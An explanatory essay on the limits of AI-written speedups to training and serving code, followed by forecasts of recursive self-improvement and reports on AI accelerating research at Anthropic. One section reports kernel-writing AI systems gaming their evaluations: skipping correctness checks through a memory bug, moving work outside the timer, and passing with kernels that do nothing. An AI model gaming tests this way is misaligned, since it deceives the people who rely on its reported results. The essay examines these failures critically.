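A token is a word or part of a word. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two of the six process the token, and the other four work out how to change the parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 60 billion operations per token. If an H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip, processes 6,600 tokens a second, it does about 396 trillion useful operations a second. Its peak is 989 trillion, so u, the share of the peak that goes to useful operations, is about 40%.

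The method fixes the number of useful operations, and no program can make the chip exceed its peak speed. The largest possible speedup is therefore 1/u, where u is the chip's utilisation. At 40% utilisation, that is 2.5 times.

Leading developers rarely publish the utilisation of their newest training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%, and lists 46% for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that Google trained on 6,144 chips. At 46%, better code could speed up training by at most 2.2 times. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a smaller, more recent run that reached 56% on 128 H100s, which limits the possible speedup to 1.8 times.

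These limits are still too high, because real chips don't sustain their advertised peak. *Deep Ignorance* also compares its run with the fastest rate measured on an H100 at the time, 794.5 trillion operations a second. The run reached 70% of that rate, so perfect code would have made it only 1.4 times faster. By the same measure, an H100 run at 40% of the advertised peak could become twice as fast, rather than 2.5 times as fast.

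Bigger runs tend to have lower utilisation, since more chips have to exchange more data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the overhead of one common kind of exchange at 10% to 15% with just 64 chips. It also warns that a job can run two to three times slower if it is assigned to random machines in a cluster of 512 chips, because the network gets congested. Better software can completely avoid the slowdown from random assignment, but it can remove only part of the exchange overhead, since the data still has to travel.

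Utilisation figures can also miss time lost to breakdowns. If a run has 40% utilisation while it is working but loses a tenth of its time to failures, its effective utilisation is 36%, and the maximum possible speedup rises from 2.5 to 2.8 times.

### Why running models may leave more room

Training processes many tokens at once, but a model answering a question produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. This makes memory speed the bottleneck. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 1.7 trillion parameters at two bytes each. Each parameter takes part in only two operations per token, so the chip does about 3.4 trillion operations a second for a single user, which is 0.3% of its peak.

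Companies get around this by answering many users together, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. By the same calculation, an H100 would need to serve about 300 users at once to use its full computing capacity. In practice, the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, and there aren't always 300 users to serve at the same time.

For serving, 1/u is a true upper limit on the speedup, but often a very loose one. At 30 users, u is about 10%, so the limit is ten times, but a perfect kernel for the same 30 users would gain nothing because the memory is already running at full speed. To improve, the system has to group more requests together or store fewer bytes per parameter, which changes the method.

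NVIDIA's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating how long each kernel would take at the hardware's limit. It covers 235 kernels from 124 AI models, and its baseline is an optimised version in PyTorch, the Python library that most AI researchers use. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that kernels running at the hardware's limit would be about 10 times as fast as this baseline in the benchmark's two main collections, and 29 times as fast in a collection based on FlashInfer, a library for serving language models.

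These numbers don't contradict a limit of 2.5 times, because the benchmark counts every kernel equally, whereas a training run spends much of its time on a few large matrix multiplications that already run close to the hardware's maximum speed. Companies that serve models at scale also tend to use faster code than the baseline. The gap between 10 and 29 is therefore some evidence that serving has more room for improvement, but the 29 is not an estimate of what a company could save.

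### What the bound leaves out

The bound assumes that the chip does the same arithmetic at the same precision. Using fewer digits raises the peak. On recent NVIDIA chips, a PyTorch setting that rounds numbers slightly before multiplying them can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times faster with little loss of accuracy. AI developers mostly reduced precision long ago and now train with 16 bits per number or fewer. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles an H100's peak again.

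New algorithms can also beat the bound because they need fewer operations. But the line between better code and a new algorithm is blurry. FlashAttention is a family of kernels for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that the first version made attention two to four times faster in wall-clock time, mainly by moving less data to and from memory. This took a new idea, but it counts as better code here because the result of the calculation stayed the same.

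Choosing a method only for its hardware utilisation can also be a mistake. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares training runs with different designs. One design learned more from each operation, but another got about 1.2 times as much computation from the same hardware. Measured by hardware time, the second design was ahead towards the end of the run. If the difference in learning per operation had been larger, the first design could have been ahead instead.

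Better chips are outside the bound too, for the obvious reason that they raise the peak.

### The kernel that saved 1% of Gemini's training time

The best-measured case of AI improving its own training code is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that proposes changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, like the tiles in Schardl's example. This made an important kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 1%.

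These two numbers imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time. At 1.23 times its old speed, it needed 1/1.23, or 81%, of its old time, a saving of 19%. That saving was 1% of the total training time, and 0.01/0.19 is about 5%. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have made training only about 1.06 times as fast.

A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a large training run, and the agent needed days of automated experiments where experts would have needed weeks. But making training 2.5 times faster would take about 90 separate improvements of this size, and that many may not exist.

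AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much time this saved in a whole model. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

Companies with less carefully tuned code can gain more. Google Cloud says that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double its model training speed. This is a customer story from the company selling the product, but a doubling is plausible if Klarna's code started at, say, 30% hardware utilisation. The same gain would hardly be possible at Gemini's scale unless Google's engineers had missed a great deal.

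### Large speedups that disappeared

Reported speedups from AI-written kernels have not always been reliable. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its "AI CUDA Engineer" (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its chips) wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. A Twitter user found that the system had exploited a memory bug in the evaluation code, which let some kernels skip the check for correct answers (the newsletter Import AI, 2025). Outsiders could not confirm the speedups, and Sakana admitted the problem in a statement (quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

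Sakana's researchers then studied the problem more carefully in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their new system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard test at the time. The average fell to 1.49 times after they removed tasks with flaws that a kernel could exploit. Some of the fake speedups had been between 50 and 120 times.

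Other teams had similar trouble. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports an 18-fold speedup that was "entirely artificial", because the program had moved work to where the timer didn't measure it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the test, lists kernels that do nothing yet pass because the right answer is still in memory from an earlier calculation.

Kernels that compute the right answer can also seem faster than they are if they are compared with slow code. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested seven models on KernelBench with two corrections. They switched on PyTorch's rounding setting, as most practitioners would, and checked each kernel on inputs that the model had not seen. The second correction exposed a GPT-5.5 kernel that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned its input unchanged. The usual test inputs contain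 no negative numbers, so the kernel had passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times.

With both corrections, the average speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means they were slower on average. The other six models did worse. However, each model wrote five kernels per task without being able to run or time any of them, and an expert who worked that way might not beat PyTorch either.

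### What agents achieve with time and feedback

Agents that can measure their work do much better. Qu and colleagues at Amazon ran more than a thousand Claude Opus 5.5 agents at once on the SOL-ExecBench problems. The agents could search the web but started without any existing kernels for the tasks. On 209 problems, their kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the PyTorch baseline, by the benchmark's own timing.

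In the two main collections, the agents' kernels achieved average speedups of 4.04 and 3.62 times, compared with about 10 for perfect kernels. Even after a very large search, the agents' code runs at about 36% to 40% of the hardware's limit. Returns fell quickly, with the first 2% of the kernels they tried producing 81% of the total gain.

Such code is hard to check. Kernels are typically about 7,000 lines long, and agents write them faster than people can review them. Qu and colleagues note that a wrong kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing. They rejected one kernel that was 1.62 times as fast as the baseline because it failed on extreme inputs, and their first replacement ran at half the baseline's speed.

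The gains are far smaller for attention, which experts have worked on for years. The human-written FlashAttention-3 reaches 85% of an H100's peak, so a perfect version could be only 1.18 times as fast. The table shows how much agents have sped up the best existing attention kernels.

| Study | Chip | Existing code | Gain from the agents' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AVO* | Blackwell | FlashAttention-4 | up to 10.5% |
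| *AVO* | Blackwell | NVIDIA's cuDNN library | up to 3.5% |
| *Ask, Don't Equip* | Hopper | fastest available for each case | 10% overall |
| *Ask, Don't Equip* | Blackwell | fastest available for each case | 7% overall |

The first two results come from *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA. Its agent worked for seven days, explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions of its kernel. In some cases the kernel was no faster than existing ones, within the margin of error. The kernels in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) beat every alternative in 121 of 182 cases on Hopper, the generation of NVIDIA chips that includes the H100, and in 63 of 124 on Blackwell, the next generation. A company would therefore do best to use the new code where it is faster and the old code elsewhere.

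If attention takes a fifth of a model's running time, a kernel that is 10% faster saves about 1.8% of the total. That is the same order of magnitude as the 1% saving from AlphaEvolve.

How quickly agents can tune code may matter more than how much faster they make it. New chips need new kernels, and experts spent months tuning both FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN for Blackwell. Chen and colleagues' agent took about 30 minutes to adapt its finished kernel to a common variant of attention. Agents could therefore shorten the period in which each new generation of chips runs badly tuned code. This benefit would recur with every generation, so a one-time bound doesn't capture it.

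### Ten months of progress, or four

To judge whether a speedup of 2.5 times is large, it helps to compare it with algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. The number of months that a one-time gain is worth is:

months = 12 × log(gain) / log(yearly rate of progress)

A 2.5-fold gain equals ten months of algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold a year, or about six months at sixfold a year.

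The rate at which AI software improves is quite uncertain because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers have to compare models that differ in size, training data and much else, and estimate how much computing the older methods would have needed to match the newer ones. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) says that the effective compute used to develop AI, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, has grown about tenfold a year. It assumes that half of recent progress comes from software. Since gains from software and from added computing power multiply, software's share is the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times a year.

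But the same paper assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, a 16-fold increase per year. If that were half of all progress, effective compute would grow 256-fold a year, not tenfold. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Forethought counts data, fine-tuning and scaffolds as software, while the tenfold figure is mainly about training. Forethought describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. A sixfold annual increase lies between the paper's two figures for software.

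The table converts the utilisation bound into months at all three rates.

| Utilisation | Largest possible gain | Months at 3× a year | Months at 6× a year | Months at 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 1.8 times | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 46% | 2.2 times | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 times | 18 | 11 | 7 |

The 2.5-fold gain equals less time when measured against total progress, which includes the growth in chips: a little under five months if total progress is tenfold a year. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving equals about three days of algorithmic progress if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about two days if they improve sixfold.

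These months are a one-time gain, and later progress is no faster. Suppose a developer relies only on algorithmic progress, which triples its efficiency each year, and expects to reach some capability in December 2028. With code that runs 2.5 times as fast, it would reach that capability in February 2028, and every later milestone would also come ten months early.

### How cheaper computation becomes capability

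A developer can use the gain for a larger training run. With 2.5 times as much useful computation from the same chips, it could increase both the number of parameters and the amount of training text to about 1.6 times their original size, since the computation needed for training grows with the product of the two. The model would be more capable, but each token it produces would need about 1.6 times as much computation, which would offset part of any efficiency gain in serving.

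If the faster code is for serving, the developer can run 2.5 times as many copies of its existing model. This needs no new training run, so the developer benefits as soon as the code is ready. The extra copies can serve more customers or work on the developer's research.

Progress usually brings a mixture of these benefits. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million times as much effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5 times is about a fifteenth of the way to a million. If the benefits divide in the same proportions, a 2.5-fold gain would mean about 1.6 times as many copies, each thinking 10% faster and somewhat more capable.

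The developer can also run more experiments. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a forecast of how AI might develop, thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, 2.5 times as much computing for experiments would make their research about 20% faster, at least at first. The speedup is much less than 2.5 times because researchers also need ideas, which don't come from faster kernels.

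## Whether faster software work makes AI progress accelerate

Code that runs 2.5 times as fast brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner. That could happen if AI systems did enough of the research behind better AI systems, because each new system would then do more research than the last.

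AI research takes engineering to write, run and debug experiments, judgement to choose which ones are worth running, and a lot of computing power for the experiments themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Coding agents mostly speed up the engineering in AI research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four weeks of engineering, two of deciding what to try and four of waiting for experiments to run. If agents make the engineering instantaneous, the project takes six weeks, which is 1.7 times faster. If AI also makes the decisions instantly, it takes four weeks, or 2.5 times faster. After that, only smaller or better-chosen experiments would shorten the project further.

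AI also seems to be getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's own figures comparing its models' decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. METR concluded in November that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

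The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at this research as suddenly as it did at mathematics, because progress in both comes from working persistently through a large number of fairly easy ideas (quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*). But checking a formal proof takes little computing power, whereas testing a new training method can take thousands of chips.

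### When each doubling comes sooner

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether, once AI could do all of this work, better software could keep speeding up progress by itself with a fixed number of chips. By software they mean everything except the hardware.

Better software means more and better AI researchers, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. The returns to software research, r, measure which effect is stronger. The value of r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

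Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research done each month. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a year. If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the one before. Research now goes twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 12 × 1.4/2, or about 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before, so the second takes two years.

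| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would happen in about three and a half years, which is impossible, so a realistic model needs a limit on how good software can get.

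The follow-up paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, which Forethought published in August 2025, adds such a limit. It also allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work and for the fixed supply of chips:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace doubles if parallel research labour doubles. The table above assumes p is 1. Davidson and Houlden's central value is 0.3, which makes both acceleration and fading much gentler.

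### Where the estimate of r comes from

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies an r above 1. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate from image recognition, where the data are best, and adjust it for the differences between that field and a future in which AI does the research.

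| Step in the estimate | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition, per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

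Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, or from a third of the median to three times it. The median depends heavily on the adjustments. Without the doubling for more capable models, for example, r would be about 0.85 even before the last step, and progress would fade. They put the probability of acceleration at about 60%, which seems about as much confidence as this method can support.

The other main number is how much software progress speeds up when full automation begins. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Five AI researchers surveyed about this scenario gave estimates that correspond to a tenfold speedup. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, the speedup rose to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times, with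 a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker systems may already have found the easy improvements by then.

In the central case, this first jump matters much more than the acceleration that follows. An eightfold speedup from Davidson and Houlden's three-month doubling time would produce ten doublings in 114 days if the pace then stayed constant, or in 98 days if r stayed at 1.2. A large burst of progress is therefore possible even if r is slightly below 1.

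Across their whole range of assumptions, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% probability that AI makes more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% probability that it makes more than ten. These figures are conditional on AI fully automating the research, with no pauses for people to check the results. They don't cover how likely full automation is or when it might happen.

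### How far software could improve

How far software can improve determines how long an acceleration could last. Most of these gains would come from new methods, so the bound of about 2.5 times on better training code doesn't apply. Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, and guess that training the first system able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸. If the two are about equally capable, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They allow for anything between 100-fold and a million-fold.

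The brain is probably far from the limit too. It has about 10¹⁴ connections but, by Davidson and Houlden's rough count, takes in only a billion pieces of data in 30 years. By the rules developers use for language models, that is far too little data for its size. More data alone might make learning between 10 and 100,000 times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden add factors for better teaching material, learning rules that biology can't use, and AI systems that exchange information without language. They lower their highest total because they may have counted some gains twice, and estimate that there is room for a 10⁶- to 10¹⁶-fold improvement.

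These numbers are far larger than anything on record. Cunningham and colleagues say the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, while the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range is a factor of a million. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a massive remaining uncertainty, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it in advance.

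In their model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is a 10¹¹-fold improvement, the middle of their range, r reaches 1 after software has improved about 70-fold. Progress would then start to slow, though it would still be much faster than today.

### The chips that experiments need

In September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on automated AI research. They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They say this could compress years of progress into months, but that limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty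 of full automation could prevent it.

A thousand times as many researchers would still have to share the same chips. Davidson and Houlden deal with this by giving labour and computing power equal weight:

research input = labour^0.5 × computing power^0.5

If each researcher works ten times as fast with the same chips, research input rises by a factor of 10^0.5, so progress becomes about 3.2 times as fast. If there are ten times as many researchers instead, some duplicate work, and progress becomes only about 2 times as fast (10^0.3).

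The exponent of 0.5 assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for a lack of chips. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits output. The formula above has a σ of exactly 1. The table varies σ, keeps the equal weights and the number of chips the same, and ignores duplicated work.

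| σ | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

A thousandfold increase in research labour could therefore make research 330 times as productive or have no effect, depending on a number that is very hard to measure.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during this time. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing per employee, computing and employees are probably good substitutes. This method gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

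They then repeated the estimate, this time measuring computing by the number of large experiments a company can afford. Some ideas work only at large scale, so a researcher may need to test them on models nearly as large as the best ones. The best models grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with researchers. This method gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

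The two estimates disagree because computing got cheaper per operation but more expensive per large experiment, and which price matters to researchers can't be determined from the data. There are also only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would be little affected, but if it changed, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong because it depends on the number of experiments.

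The first estimate, 2.58, is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe their alternative calculations as qualitatively similar, but when they calculate the price of computing differently, σ falls to 0.89, which isn't clearly different from 1. In their theory, the prospect of a software-only explosion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to become so much easier over time that human researchers could have caused one without AI.

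In reply to the computing objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from an experiment of a fixed size. But if they have to test ideas near the size of the best model, the number of useful experiments stays the same, because the same algorithms also make the best model better. AI researchers could get around this problem by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that nobody gets better at making such predictions.

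Each new AI model also takes months to train, which could slow the feedback loop, but a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. When Davidson and Houlden included this in a version of their model, their overall conclusions hardly changed.

### More copies or more capable researchers

Even without a shortage of chips, a million copies of an AI may be worth less than these models assume. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that agents working in parallel can solve many problems sooner, but that adding more of them quickly stops helping with harder problems. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like. If he is right, p is lower than 0.3 for the copies available today.

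*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which provide more AI research from the same chips, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If the tasks are complements, then even with abundant AI work on most of them, progress is limited by how fast people can do the rest. Faster code therefore helps less than it seems to, unless developers use the computing power it saves to train a more capable model. The paper doesn't model the computing power needed for experiments, so it doesn't answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

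### Measuring the loop before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, as in the earlier table, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. To keep progress from slowing, the extra 4.5 points must therefore roughly double the research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

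Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used in METR's 2025 trial, which found no speedup. Anthropic's engineers have since reported being four times as productive with Claude, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' self-reported figure is very likely too high. At 9%, an extra 4.5 points would raise research effort by only about half, and each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the one before.

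This result is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But a more realistic figure for the engineers' productivity would lower the 9% figure. The researchers also expect the effect of each point to increase as models improve, so an average since early 2025 may understate that effect.

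Naam is more pessimistic, calculating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the gap between 9% and 15% is less than a factor of two. In Noahpinion's summary of his case, OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and each increase in capability should add less acceleration than the one before. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last. Progress could still accelerate, since r already allows for improvements that get harder to find. That depends on whether they get harder faster than AI research grows.

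Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stall. As in Amdahl's law, the gains run out if AI can improve only some parts of training. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but hardware soon limits the gains there. Progress could then speed up on benchmarks, mathematics and programming while abilities that are harder to test improve at the old rate.

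### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how much research their systems do. InfoCom reports that Claude did 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, with people giving only general direction. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". OpenAI said in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Cunningham and colleagues write that OpenAI had earlier reported 100-fold growth over six months in the share of its research computing used for internal coding.

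These figures are all self-reported and measure activity rather than progress. If Claude's 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller, because experiments still need chips.

Anthropic has set a threshold for AI's effect on progress, the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR examined the claim and thought it plausible that the July models had already done so (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

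### Two years of progress in one

METR's review was part of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR judges more broadly that the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

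METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't cause the speedup. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. METR's best guess is therefore that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

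This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has several weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, which is where Cunningham and colleagues would expect a narrow acceleration to appear first. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing what drives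 the speedup would help others go faster.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were correct, the company's progress would speed up much less. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.5, 12 times the labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress and computing power grows as before, total progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast, not far from METR's estimate.

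The speedup does not show that r is above 1. Anthropic's pace could double and then stay at the new level, as it would in the example where r is exactly 1. Also, r describes what happens when the supply of chips stays fixed, and Anthropic's is still growing. A better test would be whether the pace keeps rising faster than the growth in staff and chips can explain. The estimates have gone up so far. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 times in that for Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate of 1.9 times. But these estimates cover only a few weeks, and METR's is higher than Haiku's because it includes newer, unreleased models.

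METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would be a major bottleneck over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Some forecasters now expect much faster progress. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon.

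On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. The documentation for Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated a day earlier and says the model doesn't meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. These statements can both be true because the filing makes a forecast for the company, while the documentation covers a single model.

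Much of the disagreement comes from outsiders lacking figures that the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require those companies to report similar figures, including their pace of progress and how much of their research they have automated.
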